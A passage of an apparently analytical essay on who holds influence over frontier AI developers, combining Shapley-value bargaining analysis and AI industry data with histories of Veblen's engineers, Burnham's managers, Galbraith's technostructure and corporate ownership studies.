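# Who holds influence over frontier AI development: firms, investors, researchers and engineers

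## What counts as influence over frontier AI, and where it comes from

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such systems, and they are known as frontier developers. They need compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run a system, and technical staff, the researchers and engineers who design, train and test each model. Shareholders and directors govern the companies, suppliers sell or rent them hardware, and governments write the laws they work under. All of these groups have some influence over what a developer builds and when it releases it. How much influence each has, and how an outsider could tell, is disputed.

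Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, argued in Brookings' *Researchers United?* in early 2025 that the people who build AI hold more power than their chief executives, and that most observers focus too much on the executives. Thousands of people could fill most roles at an ordinary software company, he reasons, but very few could at an AI company (he cites one technologist's guess of perhaps 100 in the world). Because the work often calls for doctoral training, a company that loses its best people can't quickly hire more. Bahat also lists actions that AI staff had already taken: resisting military contracts, asking the US securities regulator to investigate their own employer, and threatening to leave together when a board dismissed their chief executive.

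Influence lies with shareholders, founders and management if it is measured by share ownership and control of budgets. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint the chief executive, and at some technology companies the founders hold shares with extra votes. Management decides which project gets the chips. Bahat concedes much of this. He allows that perhaps no single employee can stop a model's release, that leaders control training budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and that when people resign because they can't change the company's direction, others replace them, "often with similar ideas".

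To some extent the two sides are measuring different things. Bahat is largely referring to the many small choices that staff make while building a model, such as what to test, which fault to fix first, and whom to hire. Those choices matter, but staff can make them while management still gets its way on every large question. For comparing cases, a narrower notion is more useful: decisive influence, the ability to change what a developer would otherwise decide.

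That definition is hard to apply because "otherwise" requires knowing what would have happened without the influence. If engineers object to a product that is already losing money and the company cancels it, their objection may have changed only the date. Bahat lists things staff did, including one case in which they got what they asked for, but his list doesn't show what the companies would have done anyway. He checked his thesis with people at several AI companies, who confirmed its main point, though the thesis is flattering to them.

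### Four sources of influence

Formal control is the legal right to decide, which people hold through votes, board seats or contracts. It is the easiest source of influence to document because it is already in writing. It is also easy to overrate. A board can quickly dismiss a chief executive, but it cannot make the staff work for the next one. Formal control is also often divided. Three different parties may hold the rights to elect directors, veto a sale and license the technology, and each needs the others not to object.

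Those who supply money and compute can influence a developer without having a vote. *Neural Network Effects*, a research summary from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, lists compute, data and talent as the industry's three scarce inputs. By its estimate, developers multiplied the compute used for frontier models by 4.1 every year for fifteen years, and the early leaders secured much of the supply. Compute suppliers have also become investors. Microsoft has a deep partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon has ties to Anthropic. When one company both funds a developer and hosts its models, the developer has to consider that the company could refuse to do either.

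Product variety can hide this dependence. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications*, Marciniak (2026) points out that several competing models may run on one cloud provider's machines or one supplier's chips. He calls the result private governance, meaning that a company's contract terms and technical choices work like rules for people who had no part in making them. He sees the greatest danger where the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can appeal against them. His article covers the rights of people in the European Union and reviews existing literature without adding new data, but the point about replacement also applies to AI developers. A cloud company has far more influence over a developer that would need two years to move its work elsewhere than over one that could move in a month.

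Likewise, the influence that comes from skill depends less on talent than on replaceability, which is how quickly and cheaply someone else, or a machine, could do a person's work. A competent engineer who alone understands why the last training run failed may have more leverage than a brilliant one with fifty equally brilliant colleagues, at least until she explains the failure to someone else. Skill is the least stable of the four sources of influence because documentation, new graduates and better tools all make people easier to replace.

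State authority underlies the other sources of influence, since a government can override a contract, tax a profit or forbid a sale. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and no shareholder vote or staff petition could have undone that. States can also buy, subsidise or nationalise. They tend to lack timely knowledge, however. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game, run between 2020 and 2024, in which participants played governments and AI companies. Governments in the game mostly reacted late, to the effects of the previous generation of systems. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it less weight internally. Cooperation usually happened only when a state imposed it.

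The game's three lead facilitators also came away convinced that the power to steer AI is very unequal, partly because frontier models need so much compute. This is weak support for putting compute and the state on the list, because it rests on the facilitators' own impressions and the players were acting under rules the designers had written.

### Leaving and objecting

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) introduced the standard terms for two ways people respond when an organisation disappoints them. Exit is leaving, and voice is objecting from within. An engineer who joins a rival uses exit, while one who signs an open letter or argues with her manager about a safety test uses voice.

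Hirschman argues that a credible threat to leave makes people listen to complaints, but that if leaving is too easy, those who care most leave first and their complaints go with them. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, where the most demanding customers could switch to lorries, so the managers lost the people most likely to complain. In his scheme, loyalty keeps such people in place long enough to complain.

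Exit has an unusual form in this industry because someone who leaves one developer can sometimes start another. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and others later founded Safe Superintelligence. Bahat's Brookings essay traces the custom to the eight employees who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to found Fairchild. He thinks such departures put pressure on the old employer by proving that another approach is viable. They may do so, but they also remove dissenters from the company and add a competitor to the race that some of those dissenters had worried about. Bahat would also like employees to have a stronger voice through a representative on the board or works councils, which are elected bodies that management has to consult. A board seat would turn the threat of leaving into formal control, which staff would keep even when they become easier to replace.

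### How few firms, and how short their leads

The number of developers affects influence, because a supplier or an engineer with one possible partner is in a much weaker position than one with twenty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, publishes an index that combines results from more than 50 tests into one score per model. On its arbitrary scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

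Between March 2023 and June 2026, 18 models in Epoch's table beat every earlier model, counting only the best model from any single day. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. Meta came within about a point of the record in July 2024 with Llama 3.1. Elon Musk's company xAI came closer still in July 2025, when Grok 4 scored 146.9 against a record of 147.5, a difference well inside the margin of error. Globaia, a website that redraws Epoch's data, shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 taking the record in November 2026, which would still leave only these three firms as record holders.

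Catching up with an old leading model is much easier than building a new one. OpenAI's original GPT-4 led the field when it was released. By October 2024, nineteen months later, 14 companies had surpassed it, according to INET.

Models now hold the lead for less time. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Epoch AI's analysis covers the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days. Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores as new tests come in. The latest change of leader shows the effect of this method. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the edition used for that analysis, but Fable 5 leads by 0.8 points in the later table.

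The seven-week figure is also slightly misleading as a measure of how long a company leads, because OpenAI's new models often replaced its own at the top. By the dates in Epoch's table, OpenAI led for three unbroken stretches of 200, 216 and 180 days between September 2024 and June 2026. Google's two turns in between lasted 16 and 23 days.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the leaders. Closed models stay on the servers of the developer or its partners. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones, and in May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points. The four-month and 8-point figures don't quite match, because Epoch also finds that the frontier has moved by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months.

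Part of the answer may lie in what one measures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's present level. For GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, that lag was 3.4 months in June 2026, although the best closed model at the time was a good deal further ahead. This method gives a smaller number than estimating how long the open model will need to reach today's frontier.

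The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Four months is a fair estimate for general ability, though probably somewhat low, because developers can tune their models to public tests.

Being first is evidently worth something, even when the lead is brief. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open models can do many of the coding tasks that carried Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. Customers paid that money when a free substitute was only months behind, so either a few months' lead is valuable or customers are buying something besides raw ability, such as reliability or avoiding the trouble of switching.

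Because leads are short, anyone who can delay a developer by two or three months can erase a large part of its advantage, so even a temporary walkout or a late delivery of chips is a serious threat. But if one company declines to build something, a rival will probably have it soon and the public not long after. People can therefore have decisive influence over a developer's decision but almost none over whether the technology exists. This is as true of a chief executive who wants to go slower as it is of the staff. It would change if leads began to compound, as in the loop INET describes, where the leading company uses its own AI to build the next system faster and pulls away from the rest. As of mid-2026, the changes of leader in Epoch's table do not fit that pattern.

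### What it is worth to be hard to replace

Bargaining power is what a party can obtain because the others would lose something without it. Economists have a way of putting numbers on this, the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine that the parties to a project walk into a room one at a time. Each receives whatever his or her arrival adds to what the people already in the room could make. That depends on who came earlier, so one works it out for every possible order of arrival and takes the average. In symbols, party i receives

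φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P + i) − v(P)]

Here n is the number of parties, P is the group that arrived before i, v is what a group can make by itself, and the sum runs over all n! orders.

Suppose an owner of compute and two researchers can together make a model worth 12. Neither the owner alone nor the researchers without the owner can make anything.

Suppose first that the project needs both researchers. It then produces value only when the last of the three people joins. Each person is last in two of the six possible orders, so each receives a third of 12, which is 4. The owner of the compute therefore receives no more than either researcher.

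If either researcher is now enough, the owner adds the whole 12 in the four of six orders where she does not arrive first, so her share rises to 8. Each researcher adds 12 only in the one order where the owner comes first and he comes second, so his share is 2. The shares change only because one researcher can now stand in for the other. The model, the compute and the researchers' abilities are the same as before.

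Researchers can gain or lose by bargaining as one. If the two replaceable researchers join forces, the owner can no longer play them off against each other. The owner and the pair now need each other, so they split the 12 evenly, and the researchers' joint share rises from 4 to 6. If both researchers are indispensable, joining forces reduces their joint share from 8 to 6, because they give up two separate vetoes for a single shared one.

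Competition among owners works like competition among researchers. When two owners want the same indispensable researcher and either owner's compute would be enough, the researcher gets 8 and each owner gets 2. If the owners agreed not to bid against each other, the researcher's share would fall back to 6.

| Situation | Owner or owners | Researcher or researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Project needs both researchers, who bargain separately | 4 | 4 each |
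| Project needs both researchers, who bargain as one | 6 | 6 between them |
| Either researcher is enough, and they bargain separately | 8 | 2 each |
| Either researcher is enough, and they bargain as one | 6 | 6 between them |
| Two owners compete for one indispensable researcher | 2 each | 8 |

The split becomes more extreme with a hundred researchers instead of two. If the project needs every one of them, the owner keeps about 0.12 and the researchers share the other 11.88. If any one of them would do, the owner keeps 11.88. So one can tell very little about the influence of people with rare skills from a head count alone. One also has to know whether a developer needs all of them or just some, and how many other developers are bidding for them.

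This way of thinking draws on three works. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Oliver Hart and John Moore used the Shapley value to show that an owner's power to shut others out of an asset improves her position in every later negotiation. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that access can confer power without ownership, because someone who works with a critical resource for long enough becomes hard to do without. That comes close to Bahat's view of AI researchers. The result about joining forces comes from *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (1988), in which Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky showed that workers who can stand in for one another gain from forming one union, while workers who complement one another do better in two.

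The approach assumes that everybody knows what the project is worth and that the parties always reach a deal. It leaves out loyalty, so it doesn't distinguish a researcher who stays because she is attached to her colleagues or believes in the mission from one who stays for the money. It also leaves out law, although a contract may forbid a walkout and a government may forbid the project.

The most important omission here is probably that a decision to release a model can't be divided however people please, as money or the 12 in the example can. Researchers with strong bargaining power may use all of it to get higher pay and leave every decision to management. Someone who looked only at their salaries would wrongly conclude that they ran the firm.

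### Four questions for any case

Bargaining power is at best a reason to expect influence. One has to look at particular disputes to find out whether anyone had influence. The same four questions can be asked about nuclear physicists in 1945 and AI engineers in 2026.

Who had formal control? The answer fixes who could have decided without asking anybody, and so whose mind the others had to change.

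Judging specialists' influence requires knowing what they wanted. They seldom all want the same thing, and a group that wants higher pay or better equipment may get it without affecting any decision about the technology. Sometimes specialists and management want the same outcome from the start, so the specialists' success is not evidence of their power.

One way to assess influence is to look at what changed. A promise, a new committee and a cancelled contract are very different results, and some do not last. It helps to check again after a few years, when the people who forced a concession may have left and the company may have quietly withdrawn it.

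If customers, a regulator or a rival were pressing for the same outcome in the same month, the specialists may have been decisive or just one influence among several. We can sometimes guess which from the record, usually because two parties wanted different things and only one got its way.

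## Veblen's engineers: a forecast of control by technicians, 1919–1933

Roy Bahat claims that the people who build AI hold more power than their chief executives. The economist Thorstein Veblen made a similar argument about American industry a century ago. *The Engineers and the Price System* (Veblen, 1921) argued that bankers and shareholders kept control of industry only because engineers went along with it. The book's essays first appeared in the magazine the *Dial* in 1919, and many later readers took them as a forecast of a revolution led by engineers. No such revolution came, and historians have a fairly good idea why.

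### The argument

Veblen began by arguing that mines, factories and railways depend on one another. A steelworks needs coal, the coal needs trains and the trains need steel, so trouble in one industry spreads to the others. He limited this claim to the main mechanised industries and admitted that even these could run tolerably well through a good deal of disruption.

Running such a system takes technical knowledge. Veblen wrote that without engineers' constant attention, the equipment would be "just so much junk". Early mill owners often understood their machines and sometimes designed them. As the machines grew more complicated, engineers came to work out what a plant could produce and how, while businessmen, and later investment bankers, decided how much it would produce.

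Veblen expected owners to hold output down, because a company that makes as much as it can may push the price so low that it earns less. He thought owners also held output down because they no longer understood production well enough to cut costs and didn't trust the engineers who did. He called this sabotage, a word employers usually used for workers who slowed down on purpose. He claimed that engineers could raise output to between three and twelve times its current level if they were free to run production as they saw fit, but he gave no source for these figures.

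Veblen thought engineers could end this arrangement. They made up far less than one per cent of the population, so they could organise more easily than millions of workers could. If enough of them stopped work together, industry would stop too, and they could set the terms for restarting it.

All this depends on the engineers acting together. A company could replace any one engineer, so each was in the same weak position as a researcher whose colleague can do the same job. Veblen wrote that businessmen could overrule engineers because they could hire and fire them, and perhaps also because engineers had always worked as "scattered individuals".

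### What Veblen predicted

The final essay is titled "A Memorandum on a Practicable Soviet of Technicians". A soviet is a council, and the Bolsheviks had taken power in Russia in the name of such councils two years earlier. But Veblen opened the essay by promising to show that there need be "no fear, and no hope" of a successful revolution in America.

Veblen described how control by technicians would work. A small executive council of engineers and people from transport and distribution would allocate materials, power and labour, with advice from economists. Nobody with business training could hold a responsible post. The new order would begin by cancelling all company securities, which would end what he called absentee ownership, roughly the ownership of productive property by people who don't work with it.

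Veblen thought that a strike by technicians alone could disable the country's industry in a few weeks, but that they would be "substantially helpless" to run it afterwards unless the public tolerated them and skilled workers in transport and basic industry actively backed them. They would first have to survey the country's resources, explain the plan to the public and form an alliance with the workers, and he saw no sign that anyone had begun. In his view, the engineers were "fairly contented subalterns", the unions cared about pay, and most Americans trusted businessmen and thought engineers were cranks.

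Veblen therefore predicted that the owners would keep control in the short term, and he was right. He expected business control to work less and less well as technology advanced, until the owners gave up control of industry more or less against their will. He thought this more likely than anyone taking it from them by force. In the fourth essay he declined to set a date, though he doubted that a breakdown would come within two years.

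The book is inconsistent about the engineers' mood. In the third essay, Veblen wrote that they were becoming "class-conscious", that they should be able to organise almost as a matter of course, and that workers were becoming willing to follow them. In the sixth, he described the engineers as contented and scattered, and wrote that workers had little sympathy with them. He hedged about timing in both essays, but a reader of only the third could fairly conclude that he expected the engineers to act.

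### What the engineers did

The unrest Veblen saw among engineers was real. Frederick Newell ran the federal irrigation service until the Interior Secretary dismissed him in 1914. He then set out to unite the engineering profession and give it a leading part in planning American society. The American Association of Engineers grew under Newell and an ally from 2,300 members in January 1919 to 20,000 in September 1920, according to Edwin Layton's *Frederick Haynes Newell and the Revolt of the Engineers*.

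Many members had modest aims. There were too many engineers, and employers used the younger ones as cheap labour, so the association campaigned for better pay and for licensing to limit the supply. Part of the conflict was inside the profession, since by Layton's account older engineers were often the worst exploiters of younger ones. The association's leaders had the larger ambition that engineers should direct society, and one engineer of the period complained of being a servant where he should be a master. Newell meant to win engineers this power through publicity and better laws, and he had no plan to abolish shareholders.

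Morris Cooke, the leading reformer among the mechanical engineers, had worked with Newell but distrusted him. Newell wanted to bypass the large established engineering societies, whereas Cooke wanted to reform them. Layton describes these societies as oligarchies, made up largely of engineers who had gone into business or become company executives. At the civil engineers' society, the board controlled a committee that met in secret and named one candidate for each office.

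In 1920 reformers like Cooke persuaded the established societies to help found the Federated American Engineering Societies. Newell tried to secure a dominant place in it for his association. When that failed, he joined the conservatives in keeping the civil engineers' society out.

The Federated American Engineering Societies chose Herbert Hoover, a mining engineer and later US president, as its first president. He proposed a study of industrial waste, and about fifty engineers each spent roughly two months on it. *Waste in Industry* (1921) presented their findings on six industries. The engineers scored each plant on a scale where 100 points meant total waste. They also estimated how much of the waste was the responsibility of management, of workers, and of outsiders such as customers and suppliers.

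| Industry | Management's share | Workers' share | Outsiders' share | Waste in best plant (points) | Waste in average plant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's clothing | 75% | 16% | 9% | 27 | 64 |
| Building | 65% | 21% | 14% | 30 | 53 |
| Printing | 63% | 28% | 9% | 31 | 58 |
| Boots and shoes | 73% | 11% | 16% | 13 | 41 |
| Metal trades | 81% | 9% | 10% | 6 | 29 |
| Textiles | 50% | 10% | 40% | 28 | 49 |

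Some of this supports Veblen. Engineers had inspected industry and attributed most of the waste to management, which in their report included owners. They counted deliberate restriction of output, by owners, managers or workers, as one of four kinds of waste. They also found that the shoe industry made little more than half the shoes it could.

But the engineers drew a much milder conclusion than Veblen had. They said they did not want to blame anyone, and by "responsibility" they meant only the opportunity to remove a fault. Their standard was the best current practice, which plants had reached without getting rid of their owners. The best metalworking plant wasted about a fifth as much as the average one, and an owner could take that comparison as advice on how to make more money. The shoe figures also fall far short of Veblen's estimate. Running every shoe factory at full capacity would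 not quite have doubled output, let alone tripled it.

Channing (1922), in *Engineer's Relation to Elimination of Waste in Mining*, recalled that even this report angered mining engineers when they first saw it, mainly because it attributed half of the waste to management. He thought they objected because mining was better organised than many of the industries in the study.

The movement soon broke up. Rebels in Newell's association abolished his post in 1921. By mid-1922 more than a quarter of the members were over three months behind with their dues, and membership later settled at about 5,000. Layton mentions internal quarrels, fading hopes of a planned society, and the end of inflation, which left younger engineers better off. Hoover became Secretary of Commerce in 1921 and continued campaigning against waste, with business cooperation. Companies had their own reasons to cut costs, so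 any savings that followed are weak evidence of the engineers' influence.

Veblen died in 1929, just before the Depression renewed interest in his ideas. In 1932 Howard Scott's group, the Committee on Technocracy, proposed that technical experts should run the economy and measure goods by energy instead of price. Newspapers took up the idea eagerly that winter, and in January 1933 Veblen's publisher reissued his book with a note about the growing interest in its last essay. The committee split the same month. Scott founded Technocracy Incorporated, but the public soon lost interest. The movement had no alliance with railwaymen or power workers and never attempted the strike that Veblen had described.

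### Why engineers sided with their employers

In *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971), Layton emphasizes engineers' careers. Successful engineers could expect to become managers, and those who did dominated the professional societies. In *From Progressivism to Engineering Studies* (2008), Kline notes that other scholars have since revised and extended Layton's account of how engineering became a profession, though the book remains prominent.

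In *America by Design* (1977), David Noble argues that engineers helped build the corporate system by fitting technical education, research laboratories and patents to what companies needed. If he is right, Veblen was wrong to expect engineers' training to turn them against commercial thinking. Noble also describes how companies came to own their employees' inventions. Inventors who resigned had to leave their inventions behind, which must have made resigning less of a threat to the company.

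Veblen put his hopes in younger engineers because he thought long service had made the older ones commercially minded. Later research gives little support for this. *Aspirations to manage* (1988) compared engineering students with graduates who had 10 to 15 years' experience and found that ambitions to manage were equally common in both groups. Such ambitions may have been less common among students in 1919.

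Not all engineers who become managers want to manage. Smith (1992), in *From Engineer to Manager*, warns against inferring that wish from the usual career path. Some engineers may become managers for the rewards. Natiello (1966), in *The Utilization of Engineers in an Industrial Organization*, found that engineers who asked for more advanced technical work seemed to want it mainly as a route to promotion, and thought their employer rewarded managers better than specialists. Whatever their motive, engineers who expect to become managers have a reason not to challenge managers' authority.

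Robert Zussman (1985), in *Mechanics of the Middle Class*, interviewed and observed engineers at two American companies, one in traditional metalworking and one in advanced electronics. He found that they belonged to both labour and management, and called them a "working middle class". People in that position can resent a particular manager without wanting to get rid of management. Zussman studied only two companies, some sixty years after Veblen wrote, but the engineers' situation resembles the one Layton describes.

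American engineers also made little use of unions. According to Science for the People, a magazine by politically radical scientists, unions or similar bodies bargained for about 55,000 of the country's 500,000 engineers (11%) in 1957, compared with over 70% in Sweden. The American engineers' federation was divided over whether to be a union. The Swedish figure suggests that the work itself doesn't prevent engineers from organising, but it doesn't show that they would use a union to take over industry. Veblen thought that bargaining over pay left the owners' control intact.

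### Capacity without intention

The best defence of Veblen is that he described what engineers could do without claiming that they intended to do it. Stabile (1987) supports this reading in *Veblen and the Political Economy of Technocracy*, finding that Veblen looked first for the institutions that keep a society stable and only then for a force that might change it. The defence fits the last essay well, since that essay gives many reasons why nothing would happen soon, but it fits the third less well.

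Veblen claimed only that engineers could stop industry alone. He thought they would need the workers' support and the public's consent to run it, so taking control would have required an alliance that didn't exist. Nobody has tested whether engineers could have stopped industry by themselves. The general idea that large firms depend on specialists' knowledge survived, and John Kenneth Galbraith later made a similar argument.

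The engineers of 1920 had knowledge that industry needed, real grievances and, briefly, a large organisation, but few seem to have thought they would be better off without the owners. The younger engineers wanted better pay and lost interest when their position improved, while many of the older engineers were managers or employers themselves. Specialists are unlikely to use their bargaining power to change an owner's decisions unless they think their interests conflict with the owner's.

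## Burnham's managers and Galbraith's specialists, 1941 to the present

Veblen assumed that shareholders and bankers controlled American industry. By the time he died in 1929, many of the largest companies had no shareholder big enough to control them. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, made this widely known, and two later forecasts built on it. In 1941 James Burnham predicted that managers would become the ruling class. In 1967 John Kenneth Galbraith argued that power in large companies had passed to their specialists. Owners took back a good deal of control in the 1980s, so these forecasts, unlike Veblen's, were tested.

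### The 200 largest companies in 1929

The figures first appeared in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931). Means defined control as the practical power to choose most of a company's directors. He then classified the 200 largest American non-financial corporations at the end of 1929, which together held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth.

Means counted a company as private if a small group owned at least 80% of it, and as majority-owned if the group held between half and 80%. Some owners controlled a company with much less, through a legal device such as a chain of holding companies or shares with extra votes. The Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight railways with assets of over $2 billion through an investment of under $20 million. Without such a device, an owner needed roughly 20% of the shares for what Means called minority control.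 He classed a company as management-controlled only if he knew of no dominant holding above 5%, and usually classed cases in between as shared control.

| Who had ultimate control | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Owners using a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority owners | 23% | 14% |
| Majority owners | 5% | 2% |
| Private owners | 6% | 4% |
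| A receiver | 1% | negligible |

Managers with almost no shares kept control through the proxy system. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned 0.34% of it, and the top twenty together owned 2.7%. Shareholders with such small stakes could attend the annual meeting with too few votes to affect the result, stay at home, or sign a proxy giving their vote to a committee chosen by management. Since the committee's votes elected the directors, management could in effect appoint its own successors.

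A rich enough owner could still beat management. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman to resign. The chairman refused, and the whole board backed him. Rockefeller wrote to the other shareholders, won 59% of all outstanding votes and removed him. Means thought 14.5% was about the smallest holding that could have beaten management, and wondered whether a less famous man could have done it.

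### Burnham's forecast

Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently left the Trotskyist movement, defined a ruling class in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) as a group with special control over the means of production and a privileged share of what they produce. Capitalists had both because they owned property. Managers would get both by controlling the state, which would own industry. He thought this transition began with the First World War and would finish within about fifty years, perhaps sooner, which puts his deadline in the 1960s.

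Burnham used "manager" narrowly. In his imaginary car company, managers bring materials, machines and workers together to make cars. He distinguished them from the executives who look after profit, the financiers who may want to merge the company or depress its earnings for their own reasons, and the shareholders who collect dividends. Of these groups, he reasoned, production needs only the managers, because changing the dividend doesn't affect the strength of the car's frame. He also thought Veblen had been wrong to put engineers in charge. He considered engineers and scientists highly skilled workers, no different in kind from a man who can operate a complicated lathe.

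Burnham thought managers were gradually gaining control of the economy under capitalism, as capitalists had done while feudal lords still ran the state. Managers could be content with their jobs and still end up in charge without anyone planning a revolution, so his theory avoids the problem that defeated Veblen's hopes.

But the fact that production needs managers does not show that managers will rule. People who do essential work may have little power if many others can do it. The Soviet Union was Burnham's first example of a managerial society, according to Global Policy Journal's *James Burnham’s managerialism eighty years later*. Yet Stalin's police arrested a great many factory directors there in the late 1930s, and the state promoted others into their places.

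Burnham also made predictions about the Second World War, which readers could check within a few years. The English writer George Orwell did so in his 1946 essay *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, where he compared the predictions with the news when Burnham made them.

| When Burnham wrote | What was happening | What he predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Germany had conquered much of Europe | Germany would win, and would not attack the Soviet Union before beating Britain | Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941 and lost the war |
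| Probably late 1941 | German troops were outside Moscow | Western Russia was becoming part of a German-led Europe | The Soviet army drove the Germans out |
| Early 1944 | The Soviet Union and Japan had just signed a treaty | The Soviet Union would help Japan avoid total defeat | The Soviet Union declared war on Japan in August 1945 |
| Winter 1944–45 | Soviet troops were advancing fast in eastern Europe | The Soviet Union was close to conquering all of Europe and Asia | Soviet control never reached western Europe |

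Orwell pointed out that each time, Burnham had predicted that whatever was happening would continue. He blamed this on power worship, which makes the current winner look unbeatable and slow changes look sudden. He didn't think the mistakes disproved the theory. He found it a plausible account of the Soviet Union and agreed that power was concentrating in fewer hands, but he thought Burnham was wrong about the United States, where private capitalism was still vigorous.

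Orwell also called capitalism "obviously doomed", which was the least accurate part of the forecast. When Burnham's fifty years ended, private shareholders still owned nearly all large American manufacturers. Governments in western Europe had nationalised some industries, including coal and railways, but later sold many of them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its factory managers used privatisation to acquire shares in their plants, apparently because they preferred owning property to running it for the state.

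### Galbraith's specialists

In *The New Industrial State*, the Harvard economist Galbraith (1967) argued that power goes to whichever factor of production (land, labour or capital) is "hardest to obtain or hardest to replace". More precisely, it goes to the factor whose supply increases least when buyers offer more for it.

Until about two centuries ago, that factor was land. Farming produced most of what people consumed, labourers were plentiful, and a farm needed little capital, so landowners could easily find workers and money. Land was not always for sale, even to people with money, partly because the law helped noble families keep their estates. Then settlers opened up huge areas of farmland overseas, while railways, ships and machinery required far more capital than before. People with capital could now get land and labour, and power passed to them.

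Galbraith believed that capital, too, had since become abundant. Large companies financed themselves out of their own profits, and rich economies tended to save more than they invested. But a company couldn't supply itself with specialised talent organised to work together. Ordinary workers gained nothing from the change, because abundant capital let companies replace them with machines.

Galbraith called the new holders of power the technostructure. It includes everyone who brings specialised knowledge to a company's decisions, from senior officials down to the level where employees mostly follow instructions. It is much larger than Burnham's group of managers and includes the engineers whom Burnham had dismissed as skilled workers.

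Galbraith's specialists are also less remarkable than the AI researchers Roy Bahat describes as hard to replace. Galbraith thought modern technology worked by teaching "quite ordinary men" a narrow subject in depth and combining what they knew. A company could replace any one of them but would struggle to replace the whole organisation, because building a new one is slow and expensive and may fail.

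Planning also needed specialists, because a company that spends years developing an aircraft has to secure parts, skilled workers and buyers long in advance. In a later defence of the theory, Mother Jones' *Mission* (2006) gave the example of Airbus, which had firm customers for its A380 airliner and lacked only the finished planes. Airbus later stopped making the A380 because too few airlines wanted it, so the company depended on the market more than the example suggested.

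Galbraith's explanation of why chief executives can't simply overrule specialists is the most original part of the book. Suppose a company is considering a new toaster. Engineers work out whether it can make one, accountants estimate the cost, and market researchers judge whether anyone will buy it. A chief executive who dislikes the conclusion doesn't know enough to correct it. He can ask other specialists to look again, but then they decide. If he overrules the group, he brings in information that nobody has tested, and the group can't easily question it because he is the boss. If he does this often, the specialists stop taking responsibility for their advice. Galbraith had run American price controls early in the Second World War, and recalled that he was almost helpless to change a price once his lawyers, economists and accountants had agreed on it.

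Shareholders were even further from the company's decisions. They were too scattered to elect their own directors, and a company that paid for its investments out of profits didn't have to ask them or a bank for money. The technostructure therefore had to earn enough to keep shareholders and banks from interfering, and beyond that it could pursue growth. Galbraith acknowledged in a footnote that when capital was scarce, even a large company might have to give its lenders power over some decisions.

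In 1968 the Marxist political theorist Ralph Miliband denied that any of this reliably described American economic life. One weakness of the argument is that it explains specialists' control over the content of a technical decision much better than their control over whether the project continues. A chief executive may be unable to redesign a toaster but can close the toaster division without knowing any engineering. Galbraith also admitted that leaders choose who sits in each group, and called this perhaps their most important function. A leader who can't overrule a group can therefore often replace its members.

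### Had owners really lost control?

Burnham and Galbraith relied on evidence that shareholders had lost control, but that evidence was weaker than it looked. Means warned that many of his classifications were careful guesses. He had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies, but for some of the others he relied on newspaper reports or what people on Wall Street generally believed.

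In *Corporate Ownership and Control* (1974), the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin reexamined Berle and Means's data and found that they had enough information to place only 22% of the 200 companies definitely under management control, half the share they reported. Among the 106 industrial companies, the figure was under 4%. More broadly, he objected that researchers had treated the absence of a visible owner as proof that managers were in charge. A family can spread its shares among cousins, trusts and holding companies, and a list of shareholders won't show that these holders vote together. In Chile, he and his colleagues traced family ties and found owners behind most of the large companies that had seemed to have none.

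This casts doubt on the 44% figure but doesn't establish the correct one. Later evidence from the United States favours Berle and Means. Rafael La Porta, Florencio López-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, in *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), looked for the ultimate owners of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies. They counted a company as widely held if nobody controlled 20% of the votes, which is close to the threshold Means had used. By that standard, 80% of the American companies and all of the British ones were widely held.

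Across all 27 countries, only 36% of the companies were widely held, while families controlled 30% and governments 18%. In Mexico, families controlled all twenty companies sampled. Burnham had described a worldwide change, but control without ownership was common in a few countries and unusual in most. For the United States, Cheffins and Bank reviewed the historical challenges to Berle and Means and concluded that the separation of ownership from control was still a sensible starting point. Zeitlin was right about the quality of the early data, but he probably overestimated how many hidden owners a better search of large American companies would find.

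### The takeovers of the 1980s

Scattered shareholders can't easily organise against management, but they can all sell to the same buyer. In a hostile takeover, a bidder offers them more than the market price for their shares. If enough of them accept, the bidder has the votes to elect a new board, which can dismiss the chief executive.

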